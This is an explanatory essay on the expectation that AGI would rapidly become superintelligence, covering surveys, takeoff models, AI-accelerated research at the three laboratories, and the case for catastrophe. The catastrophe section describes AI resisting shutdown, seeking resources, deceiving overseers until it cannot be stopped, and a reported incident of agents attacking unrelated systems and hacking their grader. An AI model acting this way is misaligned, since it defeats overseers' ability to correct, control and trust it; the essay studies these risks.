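# The belief that AGI would soon become superintelligence, and how it shaped DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

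## The belief, the three laboratories and the basic terms

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic build some of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems in the world. Different groups founded them, in 2010, 2015 and 2021, but the founders shared the expectation that machines would reach human-level intelligence and then go far beyond it. They disagreed about how fast this would happen and how dangerous it would be. The expectation consists of four claims.

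1. People will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work a human can, within the founders' own lifetimes.
2. AGI will soon lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every field.
3. The result will be extremely bad or extremely good for humanity.
4. It therefore matters a great deal who builds AGI first.

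A person can accept some of these claims and reject the rest. Someone might expect AGI by 2040 but think it will stay about as clever as its users for decades. Someone else might expect superintelligence but think its effects will be mixed, like those of electricity. A third person might expect extinction or utopia but think it doesn't matter who builds the machine, because nobody could control it.

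The claim about who builds AGI first gives people who expect AGI a reason to start a laboratory. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) argued that once human-level AI came within reach, the world would need a leading research institution that put a good outcome for all above its own interest. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. It said it worried that the late stage of development would become a race with no time for precautions.

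Specialists in AGI also tended to think that the builder mattered. In *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010) asked 21 participants at a 2009 AGI conference how likely a bad outcome would be if an open-source project, the US military or a for-profit company built the first machine able to pass for a human in conversation. Only four gave the same probability for all three builders, and the others disagreed about which was the most dangerous.

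### Why AGI and superintelligence are different claims

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) could keep a firm's accounts one week and draft its contracts the next, learning each job about as well as a competent newcomer. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not AGI, because it can only play chess. The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997, according to TIME, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, came up with it independently in 2002.

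Definitions of AGI have varied since Gubrud's, which covered systems usable in any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Google DeepMind researchers proposed a five-level scale in 2023.

Superintelligence is a much higher bar than AGI. A superintelligent system would outdo the best physicists at physics, the best lawyers at law, and the best people in nearly every other field. A machine that did ordinary office work slightly better and more cheaply than people could satisfy much of OpenAI's definition of AGI and still be far from superintelligent. OpenAI has at times made the distinction less clear. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", which could mean a machine just past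 the human level or one far beyond it.

Researchers gave the two claims very different odds when asked about them separately. Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They asked respondents to assume that machines would one day be able to do most human professions as well as a typical person. They then asked how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of that point, and within thirty. They also asked about the long-run effect on humanity.

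| Group | Replies | Superintelligence within 2 years (median) | Within 30 years (median) | Extremely good outcome (mean) | Extremely bad outcome (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 15% | 90% | 28% | 24% |
| Conference on philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 10% | 60% | 17% | 18% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 5% | 55% | 31% | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 5% | 50% | 20% | 8% |
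| All | 170 of 549 | 10% | 75% | 24% | 18% |

The most-cited authors gave superintelligence only a 50% chance of arriving within thirty years of human-level machines. They put 28% on the two extreme outcomes together, while participants in the AGI conferences put 52% on them. The founders' expectation was therefore closest to the views of people already interested in the subject. These figures are rough, because most of those invited did not reply, and Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences from which two of the groups came.

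### Takeoff, existential risk, alignment and compute

*Takeoff* is the transition from AGI to superintelligence. A takeoff of three months would be fast (some writers say hard), and one of 25 years would be slow. Those who expected a fast takeoff reasoned that AI would take over the work of improving AI.

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing most of humanity's future. A war that killed a hundred million people would not be an existential catastrophe if civilisation recovered. A dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would be one, even if everyone survived. The laboratories still use the idea. For example, Nolan (2025) reported in *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030* that the company's researchers thought AGI might arrive by that year and could "permanently destroy humanity".

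*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Earlier writers used the term "Friendly AI". Hannah Fry, the presenter of *DeepMind: The Podcast* (2022), gave an example in a later episode, in which a person who wants to be healthier has a system minimise their resting heart rate. The system could meet that target by killing the person, because the lowest possible heart rate is zero.

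*Compute* is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. Anthropic spent nearly $9 billion on computing capacity and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 and has committed to nearly $900 billion in all, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026). Few specialists foresaw spending on this scale. In 2009, Goertzel and his co-authors asked their 21 respondents how funding of $100 billion a year would affect progress towards AGI. Most doubted that it would help much, and many thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated researchers. If so, a small, well-chosen group could hope to build AGI first.

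### The three laboratories

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google has owned it since 2014, which is the only reason it counts as a US laboratory. In 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, another of its research groups, to form Google DeepMind. Koray Kavukcuoglu succeeded Hassabis as its head in August 2026, which moved Google's AI leadership from London to California (Constantin 2026, *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*). Kavukcuoglu said in an interview that AGI remains the guiding ambition (summarised in Mathur 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). Its newest Gemini models compete with those of OpenAI and Anthropic at the top of industry benchmarks.

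OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in San Francisco in December 2015 as a non-profit. Its founders included Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. The business is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The original non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, controls it but holds only about 26% of the equity, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Wants To Go Public*. The Japanese investor SoftBank has 13%, according to CNA's *SoftBank completes final phase of $30 billion investment in OpenAI*. Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* that OpenAI was raising money in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and planned to list its shares in 2027.

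Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in San Francisco in 2021: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. The company makes the Claude models. It listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 in the largest initial public offering on record, and ended its first day worth about $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion fully diluted, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). The founders together hold about 10% of the company. Amazon holds close to 11%, and Alphabet, which owns Google and DeepMind, holds nearly 10%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026).

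### How AI researchers regarded the belief around 2010

The best record of professional opinion from the period comes from a panel of leading researchers convened in 2008 by the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society. The chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, the very rapid rise in machine intelligence that might follow once computers began designing more intelligent computers. The panellists were equally sceptical that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. One subgroup suggested that researchers should explain to the public how unlikely such outcomes were, though some panellists wanted further work to define an intelligence explosion properly. In a later talk, *Intelligence Explosion*,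 Selman recalled that the warnings had come from outside the field and had seemed alarmist. He said that within five years a good fraction of researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception was starting to work.

The AAAI panel's doubts were about what might follow human-level AI. A poll at AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, covered whether machines would reach that level at all. Of the 123 people who answered, 41% said machines would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said machines never would. The poll probably overstates expert pessimism. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* passes on a warning that many respondents were probably students and some may have taken "every aspect" to include consciousness.

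Goertzel and his co-authors drew the opposite conclusion from their own survey. They wrote that the prospect of human-level AGI "just around the corner" was "not a fringe belief". But all 21 respondents had chosen to attend a conference on AGI, so the result is weak evidence about the wider field.

Legg said on the DeepMind podcast in 2022 that ten or twelve years earlier, the wider field had considered AGI "lunatic fringe", and researchers would roll their eyes and walk away. Hassabis seems to have felt some of this hostility too. According to a magazine article republished by SPE, a society of petroleum engineers, he stalled mid-sentence before he could bring himself to say "AGI" on stage at a San Francisco conference in August 2010.

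These memories may exaggerate, since successful founders have some reason to remember the opposition as unanimous. Among the most-cited authors who answered Müller and Bostrom's survey by 2013, the median date for an even chance of human-level machines was 2050, when Hassabis would be 74. AGI within a founder's lifetime was by then a respectable guess, at least among those willing to answer. Legg's date for an even chance was much earlier, 2028. Only a minority expected superintelligence to follow quickly after AGI.

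### The evidence for what the founders believed

On 31 October 2009, before he co-founded DeepMind, Legg gave a talk on "Machine Super Intelligence" to about fifty people at Birkbeck College in London, and ended with a scenario for the early 2020s. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) described the talk two days later. The account is good evidence of what Legg thought in 2009, when he had no company to promote, but it is not evidence of what his future co-founders thought.

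Interviews give more detail, but their value depends on when they took place. Legg gave his 2028 estimate to the website LessWrong in 2011, where it can be checked, but his 2023 statement to TIME that he had formed it more than two decades earlier rests on memory. Speakers also have audiences in mind. Hassabis has acknowledged that some of his urgent language was meant to make governments, economists and the public take AGI more seriously, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

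Private emails are the closest record of what the founders told one another in private. Many of OpenAI's became public through Musk's lawsuit against the company. They should still be read with care, because lawyers choose which messages to file and the writers were often trying to win over a donor or a colleague. The court did not decide whose version of OpenAI's history was right, because the statute of limitations barred the suit, as Eadicicco and Duffy (2026) noted in *OpenAI files for IPO*. Musk's attorney planned to appeal.

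Charters and founding announcements show what leaders were willing to promise in public, and outsiders can later compare those promises with the leaders' conduct. What these documents leave out is weak evidence of what the leaders believed. OpenAI's 2015 announcement discusses human-level AI but never mentions superintelligence, perhaps only because its founders thought it imprudent to do so. Anthropic's stock-market prospectus warned that AI could behave unpredictably and advance faster than oversight, but this is also weak evidence of belief, because a company selling shares has legal reasons to list every risk it can think of, whether or not its founders worry about it.

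Books can show where an idea came from. Legg told TIME that he first made his forecast while working as a software engineer, after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Journalists' histories of the laboratories describe meetings and conversations that left no public record, but they rely on the people who agreed to talk, often years afterwards and with reputations to protect.

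## Why human-level AI was expected to become superintelligence quickly

The expectation that superintelligence would soon follow AGI comes from the argument that AI progress would speed up once machines could do AI research. People do most of that research now, but a machine that could do any intellectual job as well as a person could do it too, and the better machines it helped build would be better researchers. The mathematician I. J. Good published this argument in 1965, 45 years before DeepMind existed, and later writers mostly refined it. Many critics accept that AI will help build AI but dispute how much each improvement will speed up the next.

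### Early statements of the claim

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio programme, Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, said that once machine thinking had started, it would probably not take long to outstrip human powers. Machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. His argument did not rely on machines redesigning themselves. He also warned that year that people would feel "greatly humbled" even if they kept the machines subservient by switching off the power at strategic moments (quoted in Wilks, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, 2019).

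Good, who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, proposed a mechanism for rapid improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good also discussed a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its replacement because it doesn't want to lose its job. He replied that the machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

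Good's argument begins with a machine already far beyond any human. His only account of how to get there from AGI was a guess about cost. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone able to build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the price. He gave no evidence for the figure. Developers have since made more capable models by spending more, which lends the idea some support, though a new generation has often needed several times the compute of the last. Good also thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive in the twentieth century, probably with the help of a very large artificial neural network. He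 was wrong about the date, but today's leading systems are neural networks.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, brought the idea to a wider public. His first published attempt at the subject, according to his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, was an opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. He wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that the world would then pass beyond human understanding. He called this point the Singularity. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He had "little doubt" that if people could build a machine equal to a human, they could build a more intelligent one shortly afterwards.

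Vinge argued by analogy with evolution that progress would be fast. Natural selection tests a design by letting animals live or die. People can solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can imagine the consequences of a plan before trying it, and Vinge expected machines to run such simulations faster still. He wondered what the world would look like "a month or two (or a day or two)" after such machines arrived.

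Vinge also noted that a superhuman mind could either think like a person but much faster, or think better. He doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight, even after a thousand years of dog life. Many later arguments for a fast takeoff show only that machines could think quickly and in great numbers. Vinge also wrote that his prediction might fail if chip designs became so complex that engineers could no longer automate the work of improving them. Hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s, and no runaway would occur.

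Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, was a teenager when he wrote the 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity*, which calculated how quickly AI could speed up its own progress. It supposed that computing speed doubles with every two years of research. If the researchers are programs running on those computers, they work twice as fast after the first doubling, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after it six months. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Yudkowsky later co-founded the Singularity Institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A later summary from the institute, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gives a version of the argument that doesn't depend on faster chips, in which machines that have made themselves smarter notice further improvements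 they had previously missed.

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom made the fullest case for a fast transition to superintelligence in *Superintelligence* (2014), which Sam Altman recommended in a blog post in 2015, months before OpenAI began.

### The premises of the argument

In its mature form the argument has four premises.

1. AI research is itself intellectual work.
2. AGI could do that work.
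3. Better AI would do it better.
4. Nothing halts the process near the human level.

AI researchers spend their days on intellectual work, such as reading papers, thinking of ideas, writing code, designing experiments and interpreting the results. But a laboratory also needs chips, electricity and time for experiments to run, and more thinking doesn't directly supply any of them.

An AGI could, almost by definition, do AI research, though a system might meet OpenAI's definition and still lack the judgement of a leading scientist. But a company with enough chips to train an AGI could probably run thousands of copies of it, so even one no better than an average researcher would add a great deal of research labour.

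Few people deny that a better AI would be a better researcher, but it is unclear whether its advantage would grow faster than the remaining problems get harder.

One reason to expect that progress would not stop near the human level is that the human brain has physical limits that a computer need not share. It has to fit through the birth canal and run on about 20 watts, and its neurons fire at most about 200 times a second. Yudkowsky argued in 2011 that physics allows a mind at least a million times faster, which would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. Games give mixed evidence about how quickly AI would pass through the human range, because programs did so in both Go and chess but at very different speeds. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the European champion in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history, in March 2016. Its successor AlphaGo Zero beat the version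 that had played Lee by 100 games to 0 in 2017. Chess programs took thirty years to go from beating tournament amateurs in 1967 to beating the world champion in 1997.

Bostrom expressed the argument as a relation:

**rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance**

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort going into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how hard the next improvement is to get. When a laboratory doubles its effective research effort, progress becomes twice as fast if the difficulty stays the same, but continues at the old speed if the difficulty also doubles.

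At first, people supply nearly all the optimization power, meaning the effort that goes into improving the system. After a point Bostrom called the "crossover", the system contributes more than everyone else, and each gain in its intelligence adds to the effort behind the next. He also suspected that recalcitrance, the difficulty of making further improvements, might be low around the human level. Existing chips might be able to run far better software than anyone had yet written, and a machine that could read well could quickly absorb much of what people have put on the internet. He therefore thought a takeoff lasting decades was unlikely.

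### A simple model of takeoff

A one-line equation shows how much depends on the balance between effort and difficulty:

**dI/dt = k · I^p**

I is the machine's intelligence, with AGI set at 1, and dI/dt is how fast it grows. The constant k sets the initial speed. The exponent p measures how strongly greater intelligence speeds up further improvement. In Bostrom's terms, if research effort is proportional to I^a and difficulty to I^b, then p = a − b.

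Suppose k is 0.5 per year. If p = 1, the solution is exponential growth, I = e^(0.5t), where t is the number of years since AGI. For any other value of p, the solution is I^(1−p) = 1 + (1−p) · 0.5t. With p = 0.5, this becomes √I = 1 + t/4, so I reaches 4 after four years. With p = 1.5, it becomes 1/√I = 1 − t/4. The right-hand side falls to zero after four years, so I becomes infinite at that point.

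| Years after AGI | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |

Since no real machine becomes infinitely intelligent, an infinite result means that growth keeps accelerating until something outside the equation stops it, such as a shortage of chips or energy. Yudkowsky's 1996 timetable, in which every doubling takes half as long as the last, corresponds to p = 2.

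Much of the takeoff dispute is about p. People who expect an explosion think p is above 1, at least for a while. Their critics think it stays below 1 because good ideas quickly become harder to find. Early evidence may not settle the matter, because the three cases in the table differ by less than 15% after one year.

A value of p slightly above 1 would not guarantee a fast takeoff either. With p = 1.1 and k = 0.5, I takes 20 years to reach infinity. Growth can also be very rapid when p is below 1 if k is large, perhaps because the laboratory can run a huge number of copies from the first day. With p = 0.5 and k = 5, I passes 12 within a year.

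Intelligence also has no agreed unit. Two researchers could watch the same machine and arrive at different values of p if one measured intelligence by test scores and the other by the number of human researchers the machine could replace. Economists who study the question usually avoid this problem by measuring software efficiency, meaning how much a developer can get out of a fixed amount of compute.

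### Objections to a fast takeoff

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated Yudkowsky in 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. Hanson thought a capable mind consists mostly of a vast stock of specific knowledge, which many people and organisations build up piece by piece. He thought a clever new design would add only a little to that stock, and that competitors would copy or buy the design. Farming and then industry had each made the economy grow many times faster, and Hanson thought the next such change might make it double every few weeks or months. But he expected many firms to share in that growth, and doubted that one project could outgrow the rest of the world.

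Yudkowsky replied that human brains are only a few times larger than chimpanzee brains and broadly similar in design, yet humans went to the Moon. He also argued that in Hanson's precedents, tools and institutions had improved while the human brain stayed the same, whereas a self-improving AI would also improve its own intelligence. He compared this to a nuclear chain reaction. If each fission triggers slightly less than one further fission on average, the reaction dies out, but if it triggers slightly more than one, the reaction grows until something stops it.

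Later events support parts of both positions. Language models got much of their ability from an enormous amount of human writing, as Hanson's view suggests. But they learned from it through one general method, within months of training, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have models of similar ability, so Hanson has so far been right that no single project would leave the others far behind.

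Another exchange involved people who later became important to the laboratories. In May 2011 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, questioned Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who took Yudkowsky's warnings seriously. The record of their call and emails, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), also includes a few remarks by Dario Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic ten years later. Tallinn compared work on AI safety to defusing a bomb. Amodei answered that there might be no bomb, or one that looked very different from what anyone expected.

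Karnofsky's main objection was that a program can't improve itself without a way to test which changes are improvements. A chess program can test changes by playing millions of games, because its programmers know the rules. Testing general intelligence the same way would seem to require a perfect simulation of the real world. Evolution shaped the human brain through millions of years of trial and error, and Karnofsky doubted that even a greater intelligence could improve on the result without long testing. He also expected teams of people and computers to outperform computers alone at designing AI, as they then did in many fields.

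Tallinn thought a takeoff might begin with such teams. Developers would use early versions of an AGI to build later ones, much as programmers use a compiler (a program that turns code into machine instructions) to compile the compiler's next version. Asking the system for improvements to its own code would be an obvious step, and competition would push developers to take it. He gave a hard takeoff this century a double-digit percentage chance.

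AI research in 2026 is done in teams, as Karnofsky expected, but he was too pessimistic about testing. Developers of language models didn't need to simulate the world, because the models gained broad knowledge from text, and developers could use large sets of test questions to see whether a change had helped. These tests are imperfect, and his worry still applies to abilities that nobody can measure easily, such as good judgement over a project lasting years.

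Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* that AI would transform the world, but gradually at first. He expected someone to build an AI that was merely useful for research before anyone built one that was superb at it. Many organisations would use the weaker system, so the economy would already be growing fast when the stronger one arrived. Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. World output now takes about 25 years to double, so even his slow takeoff would be faster than any economic change in history.

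The usual reply is that some abilities appear suddenly when the last missing piece is added, as people supposed had happened between chimpanzees and humans. Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for the ability to develop technology, whereas AI companies do select for useful abilities and so are likely to find the intermediate stages and sell them. So far he has been right, since companies made a great deal of money from AI assistants long before AI could replace researchers. This is better evidence about the period before AGI than about the period after it.

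The length of that later period determines how much time people will have to correct mistakes. The *Superintelligence FAQ* describes a slow takeoff in which some people remain smarter than the machines for fifty years after AI reaches average human ability, long enough to test and retest the systems. Christiano's slow takeoff might leave only a few years to do this.

The most practical objection is that researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a laboratory with ten times as many researchers but no more chips would have a long queue. If waiting for experiments takes up 20% of a project's time, the project would go only five times faster even if AI made all the other work instantaneous. People who expect an intelligence explosion reply that better researchers would choose more informative experiments, run them at a smaller scale and find ways to train models with less compute. According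 to The Decoder, the most extreme scenario in Anthropic's 2026 essay on recursive self-improvement was one in which only compute limits the pace of progress. Dario Amodei's broader account of what slows intelligence down deals mainly with the world outside the laboratory.

### Estimates of the returns to AI research

Researchers have tried to estimate from past data whether an explosion is possible. Their usual measure is r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If AI does all the research and compute is fixed, doubling software efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers a laboratory can run. In the simplest version of this model, p = 2 − 1/r, so progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

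Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), used values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a central estimate of 1.2. In the simple model, these correspond to values of p from −0.5 to about 1.7, with a centre near 1.2. Their central estimate favours an explosion, but their range also includes values that don't. They estimated about a 60% chance that automated research would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years of progress into that time.

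The effect of limited compute is just as uncertain. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek to estimate how easily research labour can replace compute. In their basic model, labour could replace compute quite easily, which would make an explosion more likely. Their second model used the same data but added an assumption that the data could not test: useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. In that model, labour could hardly replace compute at all.

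### Measurements of AI doing AI research

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. This is evidence for the premise that AI can do AI research, but the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The share of work Claude led also doesn't measure how much it sped up research, since Claude could lead a quarter of the work and make little difference to progress if people still made the hardest decisions.

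Anthropic has also tested Claude on some of those decisions by comparing its choice of next step with the human researcher's at difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The test covered single steps, so the result is weaker evidence about whether Claude could choose a good project and see it through.

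Figures for code output are even harder to interpret. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analysed what Anthropic's increased code output implied about the speed of its research. One argument in the discussion of his analysis was that if researchers spend half their time on work other than coding, and every result needs a fixed amount of both, even instantaneous coding can only double the number of results they produce. If code output rose much more than that, they would be writing more code for each result, perhaps to test ideas they would once have skipped.

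Researchers' own impressions are also unreliable. In a 2025 trial, METR found that experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved a lot since, but the trial shows how badly people can misjudge their own speed. In its review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's staff survey, partly for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

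METR produced the best measurement so far after spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. It reported in November 2026 that scores on the company's version of a combined benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but considered this figure very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Staff using the company's best internal model thought AI made them about 12 times as productive, but METR gave their answers very little weight.

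The doubling is strong evidence that AI now speeds up AI research, but it does not show that p is above 1. When AI takes over work from people, total research effort rises and progress speeds up, whatever the value of p. The value of p determines what happens later, once AI does nearly all the work and further gains have to come from AI improving itself. Anthropic has not reached that stage, as METR found that the company's researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

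The index may also exaggerate real progress because its tasks are easy to check, and the years used for comparison may have been unusually slow, as Infobae noted. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and was not confident in this conclusion. Outsiders can't check much of the work because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted this drawback in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster.

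The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went much further in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writing that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also reported that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Forecasters had therefore underestimated the early part of the process. That doesn't mean the same trend will continue through the later part, when AI would have to replace the researchers it now assists.

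Public data cover a longer period but are less direct evidence. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. It reported in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record and ahead of the earlier trend. These figures show that the best models are improving quickly, but not how much of the improvement comes from AI systems doing research rather than from more chips, money and staff. A steady rise in points could still reflect exponential growth in the underlying efficiency, because each point may stand for a fixed percentage improvement.

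Well-informed people still disagree widely about how quickly AI will advance. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap*. The researcher Ege Erdil has long argued that compute and experiments limit what automated researchers could achieve. In a debate on Patel's podcast on 27 November 2026, he gave 2040 as his median date for full automation, but also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

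## Why the outcome was expected to be either extinction or immense benefit

Superintelligence could do harm or good whether takeoff was fast or slow. People who expected an extreme result argued that a machine could be disastrous if its goals differed from its makers' goals, or that it could make enormously beneficial discoveries if its makers kept control of it. Many of them accepted both arguments, so they thought anything between disaster and enormous benefit was unlikely.

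### The argument for catastrophe

Bostrom and the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro developed the main argument between 2008 and 2014. It has three steps.

1. A machine can be highly intelligent and have almost any goal.
2. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, and harder to achieve after someone has switched the machine off.
3. People could not correct a machine far more capable than they are.

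Bostrom called the claim about goals the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He used "intelligence" to mean skill at finding ways to reach a goal, whatever the goal is. For example, a chess program becomes equally skilled at losing if programmers reverse the scores it gives to positions. Some philosophers object that a sufficiently intelligent being would recognise moral truths and act on them, but a swindler can understand a victim's interests without caring about them.

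The thesis is only that a brilliant machine with terrible goals is possible. It leaves open whether training would produce one, and the evidence on this has changed since 2012. It once seemed that programmers might have to write human values into code, which looked nearly hopeless. Language models instead learn from human writing what people value, and can usually predict what a user would object to. Developers still have to make the models act on what they have learned, including in situations unlike any in their training.

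Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that machines with very different goals would behave alike in some ways. A system built to prove theorems and a system built to maximise a company's profits would both do better with more computers, and neither could finish its work if it were shut down. Both would therefore have a reason to acquire computers and avoid being shut down, even if nobody had told them to. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence.

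An example shows why this might hold for most goals. Suppose a machine can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or keep running and choose among nine others. If it is equally likely to prefer any of the ten, it has a 90% chance of avoiding shutdown. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). But developers don't choose goals at random, and Turner has since warned against treating the theorems as evidence about trained AI systems.

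An incident in 2026 gives more direct evidence. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Hacking the grader fits Omohundro's argument, since a system trained to get high scores can get them that way whatever the task is. But the agents did not try to preserve themselves, and Amodei wrote that they sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. This is also consistent with the argument, because an agent has no reason to survive if others can finish the job.

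The claim that people could not correct a superintelligent machine depends partly on the expectation that it would deceive them. Bostrom argued that a machine with bad goals would behave well until people could no longer switch it off, and then act on those goals. He called this the treacherous turn. If he is right, good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of good goals. The argument is strongest if takeoff is fast. In a slow takeoff, people would probably catch many weaker systems attempting deception and could learn from them. Other AI systems of similar ability might also help people resist a deceptive one.

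Catastrophe requires all the steps to hold, so someone can find each one plausible and still think the result unlikely. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made this explicit in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by estimating the probability of each step on the assumption that the earlier ones had come true.

| Claim | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| People will be able to build AI that plans and acts with advanced abilities by 2070 | 65% |
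| They will have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems will seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This will end with humanity losing nearly all its power | 40% |
| That loss will be an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| **All of the above** | **about 5%** |

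Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10% the following year. The third and fifth estimates lower the total the most. Raising both to 90% and keeping the others the same would give 26%.

### The argument for immense benefit

Hassabis used to describe DeepMind's plan as solving intelligence, then using it to solve everything else. He told the *Guardian* in 2016 that subjects such as cancer, climate and economics had become so complex that even the cleverest people struggled to master one in a lifetime. He therefore thought AGI was potentially a "meta-solution to any problem". This assumes that a lack of intelligence limits science more than a lack of money, equipment or time.

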